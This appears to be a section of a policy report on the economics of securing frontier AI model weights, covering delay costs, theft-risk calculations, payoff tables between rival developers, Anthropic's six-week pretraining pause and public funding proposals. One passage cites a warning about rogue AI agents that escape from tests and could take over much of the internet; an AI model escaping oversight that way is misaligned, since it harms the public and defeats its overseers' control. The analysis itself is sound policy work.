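One way to estimate the cost of delaying a new model by a month is to count the profit it would have earned beyond what the older model earns. The imaginary developer has $1.25 billion a month in sales that depend on its strongest model. If serving those customers costs a fifth of that, a month's delay costs about $1 billion in profit. The loss would be nearer $250 million if most customers stayed with the older model while they waited. It could be $4 billion or more if a rival permanently took customers during the delay, or if the new model would have sped up the developer's own research.

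| Delay to the next model | $250 million a month | $1 billion a month | $4 billion a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | $0.35 billion | $1.4 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Six months | $1.5 billion | $6 billion | $24 billion |
| One year | $3 billion | $12 billion | $48 billion |

Only delays to models belong in this table. If a secure hall opens a year late but the developer keeps training elsewhere, the developer loses no lead. It does stay exposed to theft for another year, but that is a separate harm.

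The delay caused by strict controls grows for as long as they are in force. Two cases in the earlier model of research speed gave slowdowns of 9 and 29 per cent. A laboratory that runs 29 per cent slower loses about three and a half months of progress in a year. At $1 billion for each month of lost progress, the loss exceeds the $4 billion construction premium for a one-gigawatt site after 14 months. With a 9 per cent slowdown, the loss takes about three years and eight months to reach that amount.

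Over the site's five-year life, lost research costs as much as the construction premium when the slowdown equals the premium divided by 60 times the value of a month's lead. With a $4 billion premium and a month's lead worth $1 billion, this threshold is 6.7 per cent. It rises to 27 per cent if a month is worth $250 million, and falls to 1.7 per cent if it is worth $4 billion. A developer that values its lead highly should therefore spend generously on speeding up approvals. At $1 billion a month, cutting the slowdown by one percentage point saves $120 million a year, enough to pay for 240 reviewers at $500,000 each.

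Securing all three sites would raise the construction premium to $12 billion and the threshold to 20 per cent, so construction costs matter more for a company that protects all its sites.

### Setting the cost against the expected loss from theft

The benefit of security is the theft it prevents, and every number in that calculation is uncertain. This example uses the following assumptions, none of which comes from data:

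| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Chance that a state steals the weights in a year | 10% without SL5, 1% with it |
| Developer's own loss from a theft | Six months of lead, or $6 billion |
| Harm to everyone else | $200 billion in one theft out of five, otherwise nothing |
| Cost of protection | One gigawatt at the middle premium, $1.72 billion a year |
| Slowdown of research | 9% or 29%, at $1 billion for each month lost |
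| Sales lost through isolation | None |

The figure for wider harm takes its scale from a warning about rogue AI agents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI progress had to slow down. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a critical commentary on that essay, quotes its warning that a swarm of such agents could take over much of the internet and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". That scenario involves agents that escape from tests, not a state that steals weights, so it gives an idea of how much harm a capable model might do, but not of how often a theft would lead to such harm.

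SL5 cuts the yearly chance of theft by nine percentage points, which is worth $540 million a year to a developer that would lose $6 billion from a theft. Protection costs $2.8 billion a year with the smaller slowdown, so the company loses money on it on these assumptions. It would break even only if a theft cost it about $31 billion.

The average theft costs society as a whole $46 billion, and preventing it is worth $4.1 billion a year, which is more than the programme's yearly cost of $2.8 billion. But a 29 per cent slowdown raises that cost to $5.2 billion, and the programme then loses money even for society. Whether the programme is worth its cost to society depends on the slowdown alone, since moving from the middle to the low construction premium would save only $0.56 billion a year.

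Other assumptions could reverse these results. If the chance of theft without SL5 were 30 per cent a year, the benefit to society would be $13.3 billion, more than either cost. If the thief could obtain a similar model by other means, much of the benefit would disappear. The calculation also counts a lost month only as a cost, although some people would pay to slow AI down.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

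Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November 2026 but postponed it until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei announced the decision on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The main reason was to gain time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of the weights, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

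Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If each earned $500,000 a year, their pay would total more than $50 million a year. The company would have paid most of that anyway, so the main loss is the work they would otherwise have done on new models.

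Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, used modelling to reach a much smaller estimate, that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

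The result is so small because the modelled company stops pretraining but keeps doing research. It can still apply reinforcement learning to existing models. In this stage, which follows pretraining, a model learns to write code and solve science problems, among other things (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

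Researchers also keep finding better training methods while they wait. Larsen and colleagues use the term "overhang" for improvements that a company has discovered but not yet used, and expect an overhang to let companies catch up quickly once a limit ends. A training run that starts in January can use everything the company learned in November and December, so it should produce a better model than the run it replaces.

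Two to three days is 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks, so under the model, about 94 per cent of the progress in those weeks is in effect either unaffected by the delay or recovered soon afterwards.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they measure different things. Amodei compares six weeks with the gap between competitors, and Lifland asks when AI will become dangerous. Customers may well wait the full six weeks for a new model even if the company's research barely slows. For the imaginary developer, six weeks at $1 billion a month would cost $1.4 billion, while two to three days would cost between $66 million and $99 million. The longer delay is appropriate for estimating lost sales and the shorter one for estimating lost research, but adding them would wrongly treat them as separate delays.

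The two-to-three-day figure doesn't measure how much safer the weights became in those six weeks, and Anthropic did not say how much of that time it needed for security rather than alignment. The figure also leaves out Anthropic's revenue, its position against OpenAI or Google, and whether the delay changed its plans much. A reader called Archimedes suggested under StanislavKrym's post that Anthropic might have recently finished pretraining one generation of models and been about to use its computers for the second stage anyway. If so, the delay set the company back very little.

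Investors did not seem worried by the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, and a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* puts the rise at about 8 per cent, to $98.85, in early trading. This is weak evidence about the cost of a six-week pause, because the essay that announced it also announced several other measures and the shares had been trading for only 11 days.

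### One long delay or many short ones

The AI Futures Project's modelling also suggests that a short delay to every model costs more progress than a longer delay to one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable models, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland and Larsen and Dean give these estimates:

| Measure | Modelled median or rough delay |
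|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two points |
| Limit of 15% on the share of computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to an explosion in AI capabilities |

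*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are not longer because researchers can keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

SL5 controls resemble the recurring waiting periods more than the one-off delay. Every new model would have to go through the same approvals and output limits before researchers could fully use it, and if this added two weeks each time, the delays would add up. Moving a finished model into a secure building once is closer to the six-week case. A developer can tolerate a surprisingly long interruption of that kind, as long as its researchers have other work to do.

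All these estimates depend on a model of how AI speeds up its own development, and the model's dates shift considerably when its assumptions change. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI gets better only slowly at judging whether a promising result has real value. The variant puts the automation of nearly all expert work in February 2029, compared with June 2027 when that judgement improves as fast as in the original. Both versions hold the growth of computing power fixed at about 180 per cent a year. The difference between the two dates may be more reliable than either date, but if AI takes over research more slowly than the AI Futures Project expects, a lost month will set the developer's research back less, and the case for accepting strict controls will be stronger.

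## Competition between companies and proposals for public funding

A developer that can afford SL5 may still decide against it. Most of the harm from a theft falls on people outside the company, and strict security slows development, so rivals that spend less on it can pull ahead. Governments could change that decision with funding, preferential treatment or laws. The measures adopted so far mostly require companies to describe their security and leave them to pay for it.

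### Why a company that can pay may not

Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a hidden backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war, which doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that invests heavily in security falls behind if the other market leaders don't.

The illustrative figures from the previous section show how this works for two identical developers, A and B. Protecting a one-gigawatt site costs each $1.72 billion a year. Protection saves the company $0.54 billion a year in expected losses from theft and saves everyone else $3.6 billion a year. A 9 per cent slowdown costs a further $1.08 billion a year in lost lead, but only if the other company doesn't slow down too. The faster company is assumed to gain whatever the slower one loses.

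| Billions of dollars a year, compared with neither protecting | A | B | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither protects its weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A does | −2.3 | +1.1 | +3.6 | +2.4 |
| Both do | −1.2 | −1.2 | +7.2 | +4.8 |

The total is highest when both companies protect their weights, but each does better by leaving its own unprotected, whatever the other does. An agreement between A and B would not help, because both would still be $1.2 billion a year worse off than if neither protected its weights.

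That changes if a theft costs the company more than the $6 billion assumed here. Below about $19 billion, a company still needs public money or a law to protect its weights. Between about $19 billion and $31 billion, both companies gain if both protect their weights, but either would lose by doing so alone, so an agreement between them would be enough. Above $31 billion, a company would protect its weights whatever its rivals did.

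Rivals may also find it hard to make such an agreement. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that some kinds of coordination to slow AI progress are legally difficult and would need government support.

A former OpenAI researcher gave Harris and Harris a more cynical explanation. The researcher guessed that OpenAI's leaders understood the threat but believed that the government would do little to punish bad security and that they would lose their power if they fell behind. The researcher admitted having no direct knowledge of what the leaders were thinking.

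### Anthropic's change of policy

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, tied each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards and implied that the company would pause if it could not put them in place. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. SL4 security now appears only among the recommendations, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic did not lower its existing protection.

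Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new structure. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for other companies and governments to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible without collective action. The policy also makes an argument from competition. As Williams and Freund summarise it, if Anthropic slowed down to add safeguards and others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead.

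The old rules also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have to pay for expensive safeguards or even stop.

All this fits the payoff table, but it is weak evidence that competition was the cause, because a company that found SL4 too expensive could also blame its rivals. To illustrate the difficulty, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need government help, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic stopped promising SL4. Thiergart thought that companies could reach SL4 without that kind of coordination. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

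Williams and Freund, who speak for themselves and not for GovAI, were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They prefer a company that is honest about its limits to one that makes promises it won't keep, and they value the regular risk reports that Anthropic now publishes. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also think Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, and that it should push harder for regulation if collective action is the real problem.

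Anthropic now says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. If B in the payoff table made this promise, A could protect its weights with less fear of losing its lead. But if every company promised only to match its competitors, none would have to act first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has a separate section of recommendations for the industry.

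Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining in November 2026 is a counterexample, since the company delayed partly to improve the security of its weights and did not wait for its rivals. However, a single short delay sets a company back far less than the lasting slowdown from SL5 controls. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley interprets Anthropic as asking every developer to slow down while refusing to stop alone, and considers that position rational.

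### Rewards that already exist

A developer can lose customers if its model weights are stolen, so some people argue that the market already rewards security. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, warns that Chinese companies could use a stolen model to train smaller and cheaper ones, then undercut the company that paid for the original. But a state that used the weights only for its own military or intelligence work might not take any customers from the developer.

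Government contracts also give companies a reason to improve security, since a company can't sell models for classified work without approved buildings and systems. But these facilities protect only the copy that the agency uses, not the one on the developer's commercial servers.

The third reward is reputation. In the second part of his essay, Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect on customers and the press, though he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He gives no figures, and the company he runs benefits from this reputation.

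Reputation motivates companies most when outsiders can see what they do, and outsiders can see little of a company's security. Most top-level state attacks never become public, so weak defences may never damage a developer's reputation. Developers also can't publicise strong defences in detail, because doing so could help attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some information for this reason. An independent tester could avoid this problem by publishing only the security level that each company had reached.

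Nevo cited the companies' own policies as evidence that these rewards were too small in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no specific security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Security has since improved at several companies, but none of them has reached SL5.

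### What the proposals would pay for

Besides Nevo's national programme, the most detailed plans come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that published its plan in early 2025, and from Harris and Harris.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who owns the site | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government SL5 facilities (Nevo) | Mainly the government | Government | Help build and run the site, and let in only vetted people |
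| Special compute zones (IFP) | Companies, with public help to finance power plants | Not fixed, but companies run the clusters | Invest in defences against state attackers |
| Cheaper power or lighter regulation alone | Taxpayers, or people whom the rules protected | Companies | Meet any conditions attached |
| Split funding (Harris and Harris) | Investors for capability, government for security | Public-private partnership | Join a national project under government supervision |
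| Free testing and intelligence (Nevo, The Cipher Brief) | Government | Companies | Open its systems to state testers and fix what they find |
| Shared hardware research (Nevo) | Government, sometimes with companies | Companies keep their own sites | Buy and install the resulting products |

In Nevo's plan, the Defense or Energy Department would lead the work. The small pilot sites could also serve as emergency shelters for a model that was found to be dangerous only after training. Private partners would operate the full-scale facilities, much as they operate the Energy Department's national laboratories. A shelter would help a company that had not built SL5 in time, but moving its model there could mean losing most of its customers. The main objection is that the plan could give the government control over the models, because a developer whose best model sat in a government building would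 have little bargaining power in a dispute over its use.

A special compute zone would be an area where companies could quickly build clusters of at least five gigawatts. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants, and in return the companies would invest in security. IFP reasons that faster access to energy is the most valuable thing the United States can offer an AI company, so it is the best thing to trade for security.

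Saving time is worth far more to the company than saving on electricity. The Carnegie Endowment's estimate of the cost of a one-year delay, scaled up to one gigawatt, is about $5 billion. Opening a year earlier would therefore cover the estimated $4 billion construction premium, or 58 per cent of the full security bill over five years. Electricity for the same site costs about $0.5 billion a year, so even free power would cover less than a third of the yearly security cost. IFP itself estimates that power for an H100 chip costs about 5 per cent of the chip's yearly capital cost.

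Even with permits, new gas power plants need turbines, and IFP writes that the largest maker had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. It suggests using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put orders for national defence first, though other buyers of turbines would then wait longer. IFP would also use the Act to shorten or avoid environmental reviews, which projects under the Act have had to go through so far. Protecting the weights could therefore harm people and wildlife near these projects.

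The bargain also depends on what security the government asks for. IFP lists existing federal standards as a baseline, including the one RAND used as an external benchmark for SL4, but says they are not enough against the most sophisticated attackers. If the government required only those standards, it could give up its best leverage and still not get SL5. It would also need a way to enforce the deal after the site opened. IFP points to the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories and lets the Commerce Department take back money from companies that break its conditions.

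Harris and Harris propose splitting the cost of a national AI project between investors and the government. Investors would pay for more capable models, as they already do, and receive the profits from any that the project could sell securely. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on keeping AI under control, which investors have little reason to fund. Congress could hardly fund the whole project, since the biggest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the US government's discretionary budget.

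Deciding which costs count as security would be difficult. A tamper-resistant chip, for example, also trains models, and a company would gain by classifying as much of the chip's price as possible as a security cost. At a $40 billion site with a $4 billion security premium, moving just 5 per cent of the ordinary costs into the security budget would add $2 billion to the public bill. Harris and Harris also warn that dividing profits by company size could let the largest companies shape the rules.

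Free government testing would cost much less. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems using zero-days, break-ins and real employee credentials. The Cipher Brief also proposes threat briefings and a lead agency for the AI sector, modelled on an Energy Department programme that helps power companies. The agencies would risk revealing some of their best methods, and companies would have to trust them with a list of their own weaknesses.

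Intelligence about the risk of theft could also change whether protection is worth the cost to a company. If a company learned that its yearly chance of theft was 30 per cent instead of 10, protection would save it about $1.7 billion a year, just enough to cover the cost if its rivals also protected their weights.

The case for public funding is clearest for research on secure hardware. If one developer paid a chip maker to invent tamper protection, its rivals would probably benefit too, so each developer would rather wait for another to pay. Nevo wants the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund this work, and a government body to run laboratories where specialists attack AI hardware. The main objection is that research takes years to reach a product, and chip makers may not adopt it.

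### What governments have done

In the United States, the laws that bind developers mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. New York has a similar law. A company can comply by describing SL3 security, and it pays its security costs itself.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, including protection against theft, and to put them into contracts. This could reward developers that have better security, but an authorisation act sets policy and does not itself provide money. In July 2025 Congress appropriated $250 million to expand Cyber Command's work on AI, but it did not set that money aside for protecting developers' weights.

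In mid-November 2026, six weeks into fiscal 2027, funding for the year was still uncertain. The Senate committee's bills for defence, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), and for commerce and science, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), were still drafts, so any money in them for AI security could not yet be spent.

On energy, the government already offers companies part of what IFP wanted to give them only in exchange for strict security. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres and attached some security requirements, which IFP considered too weak. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with one that speeds up permits for large data centres without requiring SL4 or SL5. A company that can get a fast permit anyway has less reason to accept strict security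 in exchange for one. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that a House defence spending bill would require scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases.

Other American measures are plans or promises. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres and a centre where companies could share information about threats. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lets agencies help AI companies vet their staff. In September 2026 six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".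 Because the accord is voluntary, any company can avoid spending on security while its competitors bear the expense.

The British government put £70 million into secure hardware through its Digital Security by Design programme, which began in 2019. Industry more than matched that sum, and by early 2022 the programme had produced a prototype processor with better memory protection. The prototype was a general-purpose processor for researchers, not an AI accelerator, so it does less to help frontier developers than to show how long such work takes. Britain's AI growth zones, announced in January 2025, offer faster planning decisions and better access to power but do not require SL4 or SL5. Its code of practice for the cyber security of AI is voluntary.

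The European Union imposes the most direct legal duty. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not define "adequate" in terms of RAND's levels, and the companies must pay for the protection themselves. The EU has separately announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing sites, but its purpose is to add computing power in Europe.

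China also makes companies responsible for their own security. Its Cybersecurity Law requires them to protect their networks according to a five-grade national scheme, which is unrelated to RAND's five levels. The large sums announced publicly are for computing. IFP cites a $140 billion commitment by the state-owned Bank of China to build data centres for leading Chinese AI companies. Chinese security agencies may protect those companies in ways they do not disclose, so the published budgets are a poor guide to how much help the companies receive.

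### Objections to public money

One objection to public funding is that taxpayers would be subsidising rich companies. The large developer in the previous section could protect all three of its sites for about 9 per cent of its yearly spending. Supporters can answer that most of the benefit in the payoff table goes to people outside the companies. Still, some of the money would pay for protection that companies would have bought anyway. A government could reduce this waste by paying only for measures beyond what the law requires, and only after an independent team had tested the measures and failed to break in.

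Even if the government refunded the whole $1.72 billion, company A would lose about $0.5 billion a year by protecting its weights alone, because company B would narrow its lead. With the refund, both companies would be better off if both protected their weights. A subsidy for one developer therefore has to cover its lost lead as well as its security costs, or come with a condition that binds its rivals.

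State control is a matter of degree. State testers who visit a company four times a year have far less power over it than the landlord of the building where it keeps its weights. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed, including some in government, doubted that the government could run a frontier AI project well from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the government's role to general supervision and close monitoring of security and control.

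Both subsidies and strict rules can favour companies that are already large. A security team of 100 people costs $50 million a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of a $60 billion budget but 5 per cent of a $1 billion one. When Amodei called in June 2026 for the government to be able to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The framework Anthropic (2026) published that month partly answers this by setting a high threshold, and one of its tests is research spending of more than $1 billion a year. But a small company could one day train a dangerous model cheaply, and an exemption based on size would then leave its weights exposed. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

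Slow procurement may be the hardest objection to answer, because the work has to start early. On the timetable given earlier, waiting a year for a federal budget before approaching a chip maker would delay SL5 by a year. Harris and Harris recommend funds that don't expire at the end of the fiscal year, but admit that Congress dislikes granting them because doing so reduces its control over the budget. Slow procurement affects small pilots and testing programmes less, because agencies can start them with existing staff.

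### A rule that binds everyone

A law could instead require every frontier developer to protect its weights at its own expense. In the payoff table, this gives the same $4.8 billion total as subsidising both companies, and neither company falls behind the other. Each company pays $1.2 billion a year, and the taxpayer pays only for enforcement.

Anthropic's own proposals have moved in this direction since Williams and Freund criticised it. Its June framework counts any theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whereas California's law does so only if the theft leads to death or injury. In November Amodei went further, proposing that companies assess their security risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. Under his proposal, the government could block training or use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland agrees that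 the government should have this power, but expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of assessing risk is still poor.

A national rule would not bind foreign rivals. If a Chinese developer gained the lead that A and B lost, A and B would again each be $2.3 billion a year worse off. The loss might be smaller, because the rule would make it harder for the Chinese developer to steal American weights, which could be one of its fastest ways to catch up.

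Companies also couldn't comply with a law that required SL5 immediately, because no commercial AI chip has all the protection SL5 needs. Such a law would either effectively ban frontier models or lead companies to evade it. Many SL4 measures, such as lists of approved software and hardware limits on outgoing data, use technology that developers can already buy or build. A government could require those measures by a fixed date and fund secure chips, testing by state hackers and better vetting, which no single developer can easily supply. It could add the SL5 requirements once suitable hardware was on sale.
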